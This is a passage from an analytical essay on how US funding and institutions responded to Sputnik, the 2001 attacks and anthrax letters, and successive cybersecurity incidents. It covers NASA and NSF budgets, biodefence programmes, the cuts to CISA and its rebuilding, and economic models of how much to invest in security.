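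ARPA at first worked mainly on space and missile defence. NASA took longer to set up because it needed a law. A panel of the science committee recommended building a civilian space agency on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, and NASA opened with that organisation's roughly 8,000 employees. Its twelve-month lag therefore shows how long it took to redeploy existing staff.

### Size and persistence

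The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, received its first large increase in July 1958. Congress more than doubled its appropriation, to $134 million for fiscal 1959, according to the *NSF History Wall mural*. The agency's yearly table shows $49.5 million for 1958 and $132.9 million for 1959, a 2.7-fold increase. Another NSF history puts the increase at nearly $100 million, which implies a starting point of about $40 million, but the NSF's *Golden Age of Growth* gives $40 million as the budget for fiscal 1957.

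NSF was already growing fast before Sputnik. The same NSF table shows its budget rising from $3.5 million in 1952 to $38.6 million in 1957, doubling about every 1.4 years. Its education spending rose fourfold in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before Sputnik. If the whole budget had kept growing at its 1952–57 rate, it would have reached about $101 million in 1959, only about $32 million less than the actual figure. But a young agency probably couldn't have kept up such growth, and the budget had risen by just 28 percent in fiscal 1958. If it had grown at that rate again in 1959, it would have been nearly $70 million below the actual figure. NSF's budget reached $500 million in 1968, then fell by 14 percent in a year.

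NASA's surge was larger and ended sooner. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a working paper on the economic effects of the space race, puts the agency's budget at $744 million in 1961 and $5.9 billion in 1966, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Its share of all federal spending rose from 0.9 to 4.4 percent. Sputnik led to NASA's creation, but President Eisenhower wanted the United States to be among the leaders in space without entering an all-out race. It took another Soviet success to bring most of the money. In May 1961, 44 months after Sputnik and six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human into space, President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon, and most of the budget growth followed.

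NASA's share of federal spending fell to 1.92 percent in 1970 and to between 0.75 and 1 percent from 1975 onward, so persistence was 44 percent after four years and about 20 percent after nine. Its inflation-adjusted spending fell less than its share of the budget, by somewhat more than half between 1965 and the mid-1970s, because the rest of the federal budget was growing.

NASA could stop ordering rockets without closing its research centres, and its own staff shrank much less than its contractor workforce. In 1965 it had 34,300 employees, and its contractors employed another 376,700 people on its work. By 1988 it had about 23,000 employees (67 percent of the 1965 figure) and 29,000 contractor staff (8 percent). The two contractor counts may not cover the same kinds of work, but the contrast fits Peters and Hogwood's view that agencies outlast the interest that created them.

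### Why the remedy was to go faster

In his broadcast of 7 November, Eisenhower described American military strength, admitted some deficiencies and promised more emphasis on science and technology. Most Americans saw Sputnik as a sign that their country was falling behind. The obvious remedy was to go faster, which the United States could do alone. Reducing the danger of surprise attack would have required Soviet agreement, and arms control theory was still unfinished.

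People with existing proposals could present them as ways to catch up. Bills for federal school aid had failed for years, partly because southern members of Congress feared the money would bring desegregation and partly because of disputes over Catholic schools. Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both Alabama Democrats, were already working on aid for students when Sputnik went up. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of Hill's committee, suggested calling the new bill a defence measure.

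The resulting National Defense Education Act paid for much more than rocket science. In its first year it provided $30.5 million for student loans and funded fellowships for 1,000 graduate students, according to the National Science Foundation (1959). Only 46 percent of the fellowships were in biology, physical science or mathematics. The act also supported 19 centres for the study of foreign languages and regions. Reform of school science had begun before the act. Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist on Eisenhower's science committee, started rewriting the high-school physics course with the foundation's money in 1956.

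Plans for missiles were also ready. In spring 1957 Eisenhower had asked a group of outside experts, the Gaither committee, to study ways of protecting Americans from nuclear attack. Its secret report reached him on the day of his broadcast and soon leaked to the press. It called for many more missiles and a nationwide system of fallout shelters. The missile programmes grew, but Eisenhower never funded shelters at close to the recommended scale. Manufacturers and military services backed missiles, while shelters had few organised supporters and would have been very expensive.

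The pressure to speed up also made it hard to cancel projects. In February 1958, the science committee's missile panel advised the government to keep Thor, a medium-range missile, and stop work on the similar Jupiter, according to the committee's own list of its actions (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959). The government deployed both, and Kennedy later agreed to remove the Jupiters in Turkey as part of the secret bargain that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis.

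### The missile gap

The science committee told Eisenhower on 28 December 1957 that American missile development was technically satisfactory, but Democrats and journalists publicly warned of a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead that would soon leave the United States open to attack. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. It reduced its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites. Historians usually put the actual number at about four, fewer than the United States had.

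The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could build, but many people read it as a forecast of what they would build. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon because it was enormous, took hours to prepare and needed a large, exposed launch pad. Sputnik was therefore good evidence that the Soviet Union could build powerful rockets, but weak evidence that it would soon have many usable missiles. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because secret U-2 spy plane flights had found little evidence of it, but he could not reveal the flights to reassure the public. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the new estimate showed no Soviet lead.

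### What the space race did for the economy

Supporters of large research programmes often claim that the Moon landings paid for themselves through new technology. This is hard to test because NASA gave contracts to firms that were already strong in useful technologies, and those firms might have grown anyway.

To deal with this problem, Kantor and Whalley used Soviet technology to identify the American industries that a space programme would need. They measured how closely American patents from before 1958 matched the technical vocabulary of declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme. They classed an industry in a county as having "high space capability" if its patents matched the reports more closely than the median. Soviet engineers chose technology that spaceflight required, so their choices did not depend on which American firms looked promising to NASA.

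Their data cover 19 manufacturing industries in 86 urban counties between 1947 and 1992. In simplified form, the model is:

Y = a + b₁·H·R + b₂·H·P + b₃·H·R·S + b₄·H·P·S + controls

Y is an outcome such as employment. H is 1 for high space capability, R is 1 during the space race (1959–72), P is 1 afterwards (1973–92), and S is 1 for transport equipment and electronics, the two industries that received nearly 90 percent of NASA's manufacturing contracts. The main estimates, b₃ and b₄, measure how much more these two industries grew in capable counties than elsewhere, minus the same difference for other industries. Subtracting that difference removes any general advantage of the capable counties, such as better universities, as long as it helped all industries there equally. Growth before 1958 had been similar, which makes the comparison more credible.

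*Technological spillovers* (Kantor and Whalley, American Economic Association, 2025) found that employment, output and capital grew by 35 to 50 percent at favoured firms. But these firms did not become noticeably more productive, and the study found no gains for other industries in the same counties or for neighbouring counties. The effects were not much larger by the early 1990s, when new technology would have had time to spread.

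Kantor and Whalley also calculated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each dollar the government spends. The working paper gave 1.6, close to the 1.8 it cited for other government spending. The version published in 2025 gives only about 0.3, while Florida State University (2026) gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the usual range for other spending. The estimate changed about fivefold between versions, so the exact multiplier deserves little confidence. By either estimate, though, a dollar spent on the space race raised output no more than a dollar of other government spending, and the published abstract describes "only modest economic effects" (Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*).

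The comparison could miss benefits that reached the whole country. For example, the Apollo guidance computer was an important early use of integrated circuits, and cheaper circuits helped manufacturers everywhere. The study also excludes NASA's own laboratories and its work with universities, where basic discoveries were more likely, though universities accounted for only 1.7 percent of employment on NASA's work in 1965. Kantor thinks the programme mostly combined existing ideas and developed them faster, which would explain the small spillovers.

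Whalley argues that people should judge such a programme by how much they value its mission. The United States landed men on the Moon before the Soviet Union, so the surge achieved what Kennedy had promised. The spy satellite may have done more to reduce the danger of war than anything else the surge produced. Eisenhower approved the first American spy satellite programme in February 1958, and satellites later let each side check the other's missile forces without sending inspectors.

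### How Sputnik helped the case for a test ban

Before Sputnik, the scientists with access to Eisenhower mostly worked for the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which made nuclear weapons. In June 1957 Edward Teller and two colleagues from a weapons laboratory told him about a possible bomb that would kill with radiation but leave little contamination. Developing it would require more nuclear tests. Jacobson and Stein note that Eisenhower spoke more cautiously about a test ban the next day than he had a week earlier.

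The science committee that joined the White House that December included physicists such as Hans Bethe, who were more willing to limit testing. In January 1958 its disarmament panel asked for studies of what each country would lose if testing stopped and whether anyone could detect cheating. A group under Bethe reported in March, but its members could not agree whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily, according to a State Department record. At a meeting in Puerto Rico in April, the committee concluded that a halt would be greatly to the country's technical advantage.

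Later that month, the American and Soviet governments began the exchange that led to the Geneva Conference of Experts in July and August, nine months after Sputnik. James Fisk of the science committee led the American delegation. The experts agreed on a worldwide system for detecting secret tests. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn, and none resumed until September 1961.

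The committee was only one cause of this. The Soviet Union had announced at the end of March that it would stop testing, which put political pressure on Washington, and more than 9,000 scientists had signed a petition for an immediate halt. Eisenhower saw the appeal of a moratorium as early as 1954 but was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission, according to the National Security Archive. The committee probably mattered most because it gave him qualified scientists who disagreed with the Commission. Without Sputnik, those scientists might not have had direct access to him in 1958.

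Even so, part of their case was that a halt would preserve an American lead in weapons technology that the country would otherwise lose. The committee also spent much of its time on the arms race. Of the 37 entries in its list of actions up to May 1959, the first 14 are about weapons, warning systems and other military matters, and 10 deal with limiting arms or detecting violations.

So the White House pursued risk reduction despite the rivalry, but few people and little money went into it. In 1958 the State Department had no scientists qualified to work on arms control. Jacobson and Stein suspect that poor preparation was one reason Eisenhower's August offer was so vague about which other arms agreements a permanent ban would depend on. The Geneva system also had a serious flaw. Data from American tests that October showed that underground explosions were harder to identify than the experts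 had thought, and the 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests.

In fiscal 1960 and 1961, the government provided $51 million for Project Vela, the main programme of research on detecting nuclear tests. NASA's budget for 1961 alone was more than fourteen times as large. Vela still transformed the study of earthquakes by supplying modern instruments to stations around the world. ARPA, an agency the Defense Department had created to compete with the Soviet Union, managed the project.

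## How the September 11 attacks redirected security and biodefence spending

Congress acted even faster in 2001 than it had after Sputnik. On 11 September hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, and a week later President George W. Bush signed an emergency appropriation of $40 billion. Over the next few weeks, letters containing anthrax reached news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. No evidence connects the letters to the hijackers, but they arrived so soon after the hijackings that officials treated the two attacks as one danger and began preparing for terrorists with biological weapons.

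### A new department and a guaranteed buyer

Bush at first resisted calls for a homeland security department, but he signed the law creating one on 25 November 2002, 14 months after the attacks. The department brought together 22 agencies and programmes, with about 180,000 employees according to Cornell Policy Review's *The Lessons from Katrina*. Most of them already worked for the government, so the department's size is poor evidence of how much effort grew. Its parts also kept their own budgets. *Department of Homeland Security*, a chapter of the president's budget for fiscal 2017, lists more than 70 separate appropriations.

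Biodefence funding came sooner. On 10 January 2002, four months after the hijackings, Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation, which included $1.1 billion for disease surveillance, hospitals and other preparedness (*Giants on Clay Feet*).

Drug companies needed a different incentive because the government was almost the only possible customer for a smallpox drug or a new anthrax vaccine, and it might lose interest before a product was ready. Project BioShield reserved $5.6 billion in advance to reassure the companies. Congress provided the money in the fiscal 2004 budget, and Bush signed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004, 34 months after the attacks.

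BioShield paid mainly on delivery, so companies had to finance years of development themselves. The largest early contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market. The government cancelled the contract in December 2006 after repeated delays. That month a new law created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies during late-stage development. According to its parent department, HHS, no other federal agency does this.

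### How fast biodefence grew, and how long it lasted

The journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, later renamed *Health Security*, published a yearly count of federal spending on civilian biodefence. The table takes its 2001 and 2005 figures from an early edition of this count and its later figures from Sell and Watson (2013), *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*. The wider count comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* and includes spending to protect soldiers and the Postal Service. Both columns leave out BioShield because Congress funded it in three large sums for use over ten years.

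| Fiscal year | Civilian biodefence ($ billion) | Wider count ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 2002 | – | 5.0 |
| 2003 | – | 5.6 |
| 2004 | – | 6.3 |
| 2005 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 2006 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 2008 | 5.5 | 6.8 (request) |
| 2010 | 5.7 | – |
| 2012 | 5.6 | – |
| 2014 (request) | 6.4 | – |

Fiscal 2001 is a good baseline because it ended on 30 September. Civilian biodefence spending grew about twelvefold between 2001 and 2005, doubling every 1.1 years on average. The wider count grew only fivefold but added more money, $5.7 billion compared with $4.7 billion, because it started from a larger base. Nearly two-thirds of that increase came in the first year.

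Spending then stayed level for years, although no similar attack followed. Civilian biodefence funding in 2012 was still 95 percent of its 2006 level, or about 84 percent after inflation. NASA's funding had fallen much faster after its peak.

Within the total, funding shifted away from local health services. NIH's biodefence research held steady at about $1.6 billion a year from 2005 to 2008. But the fiscal 2014 budget request would have left grants for state and local health preparedness 30 percent below their 2002 level, and hospital preparedness grants 46 percent below their 2006 level.

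### From biodefence to health security

Much of this money went to programmes that also had other aims, such as preparing hospitals for any disaster. Sell and Watson found that such programmes made up 88 percent of the 2014 request. Of the $78.8 billion in their series from 2001 to 2014, including BioShield, only $13.9 billion went to programmes solely for biodefence. Agencies had also begun to merge biodefence with other work in their budgets, which made biodefence spending appear higher than it was.

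The journal later widened its count to "health security", which also covers nuclear and chemical threats, pandemic influenza and major disasters. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, put the total for fiscal 2017 at $12.9 billion, with about 13 percent for bioterrorism. Combining the two series makes spending appear to almost double in three years, mostly because of the new definition. Under that definition, funding was due to fall by almost $800 million in 2017. The government keeps no official total.

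Congress seems to have protected this wider programme. *President’s proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2017) reports a proposed cut of $1.25 billion, or 9 percent, which implies that the president requested about $12.6 billion. The centre's next edition, *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018), implies that the programmes received about $14.2 billion in 2018.

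### Preparing for the last attack

Governments often spend most on preventing a repeat of the attack they have just suffered. Preparing for a repeat makes sense for earthquakes, because strengthening buildings doesn't change where the next one strikes, but terrorists can respond by choosing another target or method. Hijackings fell after American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, but the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased, so some of the danger had shifted to other forms of attack.

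After 2001, airline passengers had to take off their shoes because one man had hidden a bomb in his, and give up most liquids because of a plot in 2006. Such rules can be worthwhile if the same method would otherwise be easy to use again, but they are a poor guide to how much a country should spend on other dangers.

Most biodefence money went to detecting attacks and treating victims. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $874 million for prevention, less than 2 percent of the total, across fiscal 2001 to 2007 and the 2008 budget request. Most of the prevention money was for work in the former Soviet Union, such as securing dangerous materials. The center campaigns for such work, which also costs less than buying vaccines for a whole country. Even so, agencies planned to spend about twice as much on new or improved research laboratories as on prevention.

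### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005 *Science* published an open letter to the director of NIH. According to Miller in *Scientists*, 758 microbiologists signed it. They argued that biodefence was drawing money and researchers away from work that mattered more to public health. They compared grants made in two periods by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this research.

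| Subject of grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes on the government's list of likely weapons | 33 | 497 | 15-fold |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% |
| Microbes used as models in basic research | 490 | 289 | −41% |

NIAID's reply, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), pointed out that the second period was eight months shorter than the first. Adjusting for this reduces the two declines to about 16 and 32 percent. A more serious problem was that the original letter covered grants from only four review panels, while 21 panels handled NIAID's applications in bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 in 2004.

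NIAID said that biodefence money was an addition to its budget. The administration had decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on this research and could have given the money to another department. NIAID's non-biodefence budget rose from $2.0 billion in 2001 to $2.6 billion in 2005. The number of non-biodefence research grants rose from 3,242 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, a decline NIAID attributed to rising costs and a flattening budget.

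These totals are good evidence against a general loss of money, but they don't settle the dispute. They cover everything from AIDS to malaria, so basic research on bacteria could have shrunk while the totals grew. NIAID's chart of bacterial physiology grants shows growth, but it seems to include biodefence grants. The institute had earlier diverted $233 million from existing grants to fund an anthrax vaccine, on orders from the White House budget office. When asked whether researchers were leaving other fields, NIAID replied that scientists naturally move to new problems, but gave no count.

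The line between biodefence and other microbiology research was also unclear. Once NIAID had a biodefence budget, it moved studies of anthrax and plague there from its general microbiology budget, which freed money for research on other microbes. Biodefence funds also supported work on tuberculosis, influenza and food poisoning, and spending on *Salmonella* nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2004. The letter was probably right that priorities had shifted sharply, but its figures exaggerate what other research lost.

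### Disaster management before Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) joined the new Department of Homeland Security in March 2003. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the attacks gave little reason to move it. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, and the clearer failures were in intelligence and immigration control. The FBI and the CIA were better placed to prevent another attack but stayed outside the department, while FEMA had too little political support to resist the move.

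FEMA lost responsibility for preparedness to another part of the Department of Homeland Security. Federal plans put terrorism ahead of floods and hurricanes, and grants helped local agencies buy equipment for responding to chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. The grant formula guaranteed every state a share regardless of its risk, which left some small cities with plenty of money while New York and Washington had too little. The department later gave risk more weight in the formula.

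Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. Federal help was slow and confused. *Using Organizations* blames the government's shift in focus to terrorism for weakening FEMA's ability to provide relief. Birkland agrees that the new priorities did serious damage, but he shows that FEMA's decline began before September 11. Early in 2001 the Bush administration ended Project Impact, which helped communities reduce damage from future disasters.

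The focus on terrorism probably made the response to Hurricane Katrina worse, but nobody can say how many deaths it caused, because New Orleans also failed to carry out its own emergency plan and the storm might have overwhelmed even a well-run FEMA. In 2006 Congress returned responsibility for preparedness to FEMA.

### When protection adds risk

Research on dangerous microbes needs secure laboratories, but an accident or theft could happen at any of them. GAO, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the number of registered American laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. If the accident rate per laboratory stayed the same, the expected number of accidents would more than triple. GAO found that no agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk from these laboratories or deciding how many the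 country needed.

A 2002 law tightened security by requiring laboratories that held the most dangerous microbes to register, and requiring the FBI to check the people who handled them. But in 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army facility had been mistakenly sending out live anthrax for years. The shipments reached well over a hundred laboratories, though nobody is known to have fallen ill.

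The anthrax letters of 2001 may have come from the biodefence programme itself. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, and that the genetic link to a flask in Ivins's laboratory was weaker than the FBI had suggested. The FBI replied that it had also relied on ordinary detective work, including records of Ivins's late-night hours in the laboratory.

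If the FBI was right, the country responded to an insider's attack by giving many more people access to the same kind of material. The committee's doubts make the FBI's conclusion less certain, but they are not evidence that foreign terrorists sent the letters.

### Was the spending worth it?

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks. They asked how many attacks would otherwise have to succeed each year to justify this. In simplified form, the answer is

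n = C / (L × r)

C is the extra yearly cost, L is the loss from one attack, and r is the share of the risk that the extra spending removes. Mueller and Stewart set r at 45 percent, which they considered generous. For a car bomb like the one that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, assumed to cause $100 million of damage, the spending is worthwhile only if 1,667 attacks would otherwise succeed every year, or more than four a day. For an attack that costs $200 billion, roughly the scale of September 11, the threshold is one every 14 months.

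The main objection to this test is that it gives too little weight to rare catastrophes. If a nuclear attack on a city would cost $5 trillion, the same formula requires only one such attack every 30 years to justify the spending. Mueller and Stewart think terrorists are very unlikely to manage such an attack. Most of the plots police have uncovered were small and amateurish, but past plots are weak evidence about an event that has never happened.

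Others argue that attacks are rare because the spending works. NEMA's *Homeland Security Grant Return on Investment* (2018), which defends the grants on behalf of state emergency managers, points out that no attack on the scale of September 11 has followed. But there had been none before 2001 either, so 17 years without one is weak evidence that the spending works.

Mueller and Stewart's method is more useful for comparing individual measures. In an earlier study, they estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while armed marshals on flights cost $180 million per life saved. Both measures protect against another September 11, so preparing for a repeat of the last attack can be cheap and sensible or extremely wasteful, depending on the measure.

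### What was ready in 2020

By 2014 BioShield had added 11 products to the national stockpile, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, mostly against anthrax, smallpox, botulism and radiation. None of them helped against COVID-19. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 1 percent of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. The government had distributed tens of millions of masks from it during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the stockpile's budget had gone to one company's anthrax vaccines.

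An unused vaccine may still have been worth buying, just as fire insurance is in a year without a fire. But masks would have helped against many diseases. Hospitals were also poorly prepared, and Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli (2020), in *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States*, found that the only federal programme for preparing them was cut consistently from 2003 to 2018.

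BARDA was more useful because its staff and methods did not depend on one microbe. It had spent years sharing development costs with drug companies, including through flexible contracts for new antibiotics (*Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*). In early 2020, before Operation Warp Speed existed, it began funding Johnson & Johnson and Moderna. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine used the same carrier virus as its Ebola vaccine, which BARDA had also supported.

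BARDA's manufacturing preparations worked less well. In 2012 it paid Emergent BioSolutions, the maker of the anthrax vaccines, to keep a factory in Baltimore ready for an emergency. In 2021 the factory contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and regulators halted production there for months. Other factories supplied most of the vaccine Americans received.

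## Cybersecurity: repeated incidents and gradual growth

Effort on computer security has grown for decades without a surge like the one that followed the September 11 attacks, although specialists warned of the problem early. In October 1967 ARPA, the Defense Department agency created after Sputnik, set up a task force on protecting classified information in shared computers. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is often called the Ware report after the task force's chairman, Willis Ware. The Defense Science Board restricted the report's distribution because readers might take it for official policy, even though a good technical library held the same information. The report launched computer security within the Defense Department, according to Ware (2000), but the government kept it classified for nine years.

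The first shock came in November 1988, when a graduate student released the Morris worm. It infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989). University experts cleared most sites within two days, and the worm did no permanent damage, though a few changes could have made it destructive. Within weeks, the Defense Department paid for a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University to take reports of attacks and help victims. No large programme followed, and in June 1989 GAO was still asking for one body to take responsibility for security across the internet. The next month, it told Congress that federal computer-crime law did not specifically cover viruses.

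### What followed later incidents

| Incident | Main measure | Lag | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, April 2007: attackers flood bank, newspaper and government websites with traffic | NATO cyber defence centre in Tallinn, May 2008 | 12 months | No, it does research and training |
| US personnel records, June 2015: officials reveal the theft of records on about 22 million people | Cybersecurity Act, December 2015 | 6 months | For federal agencies; companies share information voluntarily |
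| WannaCry and NotPetya, May and June 2017: self-spreading programs disable computers in many countries | Law creating the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), November 2018 | 18 months | No new duties for companies |
| SolarWinds, December 2020: investigators find that Russian spies hid code in a widely used software update | Executive order on federal networks and software, May 2021 | 5 months | For agencies, and for their suppliers through contracts |
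| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021: criminals lock a fuel company's files and demand a ransom | Security directive for pipelines, May 2021 | 3 weeks | Yes, for major pipeline operators |

Most of these lags are no longer than those after Sputnik, but each measure was narrow. Only the pipeline directive placed direct new duties on private companies. Colonial had shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers were queuing at petrol stations. The Transportation Security Administration had relied on voluntary guidelines, but it already had authority over pipelines, so it could act without a new law. The Tallinn centre was also partly planned already, because Estonia had proposed it in 2004.

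The connection between the 2017 attacks and CISA is the weakest in the table. Officials had wanted the reorganisation for years, and the law mostly gave a new name and status to an existing part of the Department of Homeland Security.

The attack on Colonial also helped produce a much broader law. In March 2022, ten months after the attack, Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finalise it, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026)). Many companies objected to its cost and its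 overlap with existing rules.

CISA sent a final version of the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The law came ten months after the attack, but the duty to report will begin more than five years after it.

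### Was the growth slow?

The table compares several kinds of spending with possible measures of need. The two worldwide figures are estimates by Gartner, a market research firm, and the federal figures are White House requests for civilian agencies. None is adjusted for inflation.

| | Start | End | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security spending worldwide | $71 billion (2014) | $193 billion (2024) | 2.7 | 6.9 years |
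| All spending on information technology | $3.7 trillion (2014) | $5.1 trillion (2024) | 1.4 | 22 years |
| US federal civilian cybersecurity | $9.8 billion (fiscal 2022) | $13.0 billion (fiscal 2025) | 1.3 | 7.4 years |
| CISA's budget | $1.7 billion (fiscal 2019) | $2.9 billion (fiscal 2024) | 1.7 | 6.5 years |
| Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre | $3.5 billion (2019) | $16.6 billion (2024) | 4.7 | 2.2 years |

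Effort on cybersecurity grew slowly compared with spending on AIDS research in the 1980s and biodefence after 2001, which doubled about once a year. But security spending grew much faster than total spending on information technology, rising from about 2 percent of it to nearly 4 percent. Gartner has changed its categories, so part of that increase may be due to relabelling.

Reported losses grew nearly three times as much as CISA's budget. However, many of these losses come from investment fraud and other scams that better-protected computers would not stop, and victims may also have become more willing to report crimes. The figures are good evidence that online crime has become a larger problem, but they don't show that spending on computer security fell behind by the same amount.

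### CISA's cuts and new hiring

CISA's growth ended in 2025. Conservatives accused it of censorship because of its work on election misinformation, and in April *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people. Roughly 1,000, nearly a third of the workforce, left within months. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that some of those who left had tested federal defences by simulating attacks.

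By January 2026 CISA had 2,389 employees, and the administration then asked Congress to eliminate another 867 jobs and cut the agency's budget by $386 million (MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs* (2026)). ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* (2026) puts the proposed budget cut at about $700 million, perhaps because it compares the request with a different budget.

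Later in 2026, after a series of incidents including break-ins by AI agents, the administration began to rebuild CISA. The White House said the agency had waived hiring limits, added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). In June the homeland security secretary had said hiring about 600 people could take a year. By September, about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance. CISA survived, as Peters and Hogwood would have expected, but it lost staff much faster than it could replace them.

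### Who pays for insecure software

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) argues that systems are often insecure because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses when the systems fail. For example, American banks had to refund a customer who disputed a cash machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could more easily reject such complaints, which made them careless. They spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud.

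Software makers face a similar incentive. A company that spends another year removing flaws may lose the market to one that releases first, because customers may find it hard to switch later. Buyers usually cannot tell which of two programs is safer, so they have little reason to pay more for either. If an attacker later uses a flaw to rob the buyer's customers, most of the loss falls on those customers, who had no say in how the software was written or who bought it.

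### How much a company should spend

Even a company that bears all its own losses should usually spend well below what it expects to lose. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled this choice. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. Let L be the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks, so the expected loss is vL. If the company spends z on security, the probability of success falls from v to S, and the net benefit is

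(v − S) × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Where that point lies depends on how quickly S falls. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar achieves less than the one before, and they work through two families of functions with this property. A simpler function, which Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, says leads to the same limit, is

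S = v × e^(−kz)

where k measures how effective the spending is. The first dollar then reduces the expected loss by x = kvL dollars. If x is below 1, security costs more than it saves, and the company should spend nothing. Otherwise, the best amount is ln(x)/k, which as a share of the expected loss is

ln(x) / x

This share is small when x is just above 1, because security is barely worth buying, and when x is very large, because a little money removes nearly all of the risk. It peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent, when x = e (about 2.72).

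Suppose L is $10 million and v is 40 percent, so the expected loss is $4 million. If every $1 million spent on security halves the chance of a successful attack, k is 0.69 per million dollars and x is 2.8. The company should then spend $1.47 million, about 37 percent of the expected loss, which would reduce that loss to $1.44 million. If every $100,000 halved the chance, the company should spend only about $480,000, or 12 percent of the original $4 million.

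Now suppose customers' expected losses are another $12 million, which the company doesn't have to repay. The total expected loss is $16 million, and the best amount to spend for everyone together is $3.47 million. The company will spend $2 million too little even if it applies the formula correctly to its own losses. Making it liable for its customers' losses would fix this.

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37 percent limit only for their two families of functions and left open whether it held for others. Willemson found functions that meet all their conditions and justify spending nearly 50 percent of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, he found others that justify spending almost all of it. In his examples, a company can nearly or completely eliminate a threat for a fixed sum, which makes it worthwhile to keep spending.

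Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets, so the limit should not guide spending on a national power grid. And most companies have only a rough idea of v, k or L.

### What disclosure laws achieved

In 2003 California began requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Every other state had passed a similar law by 2018. Supporters hoped that people would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit records, and that companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment and lost sales.

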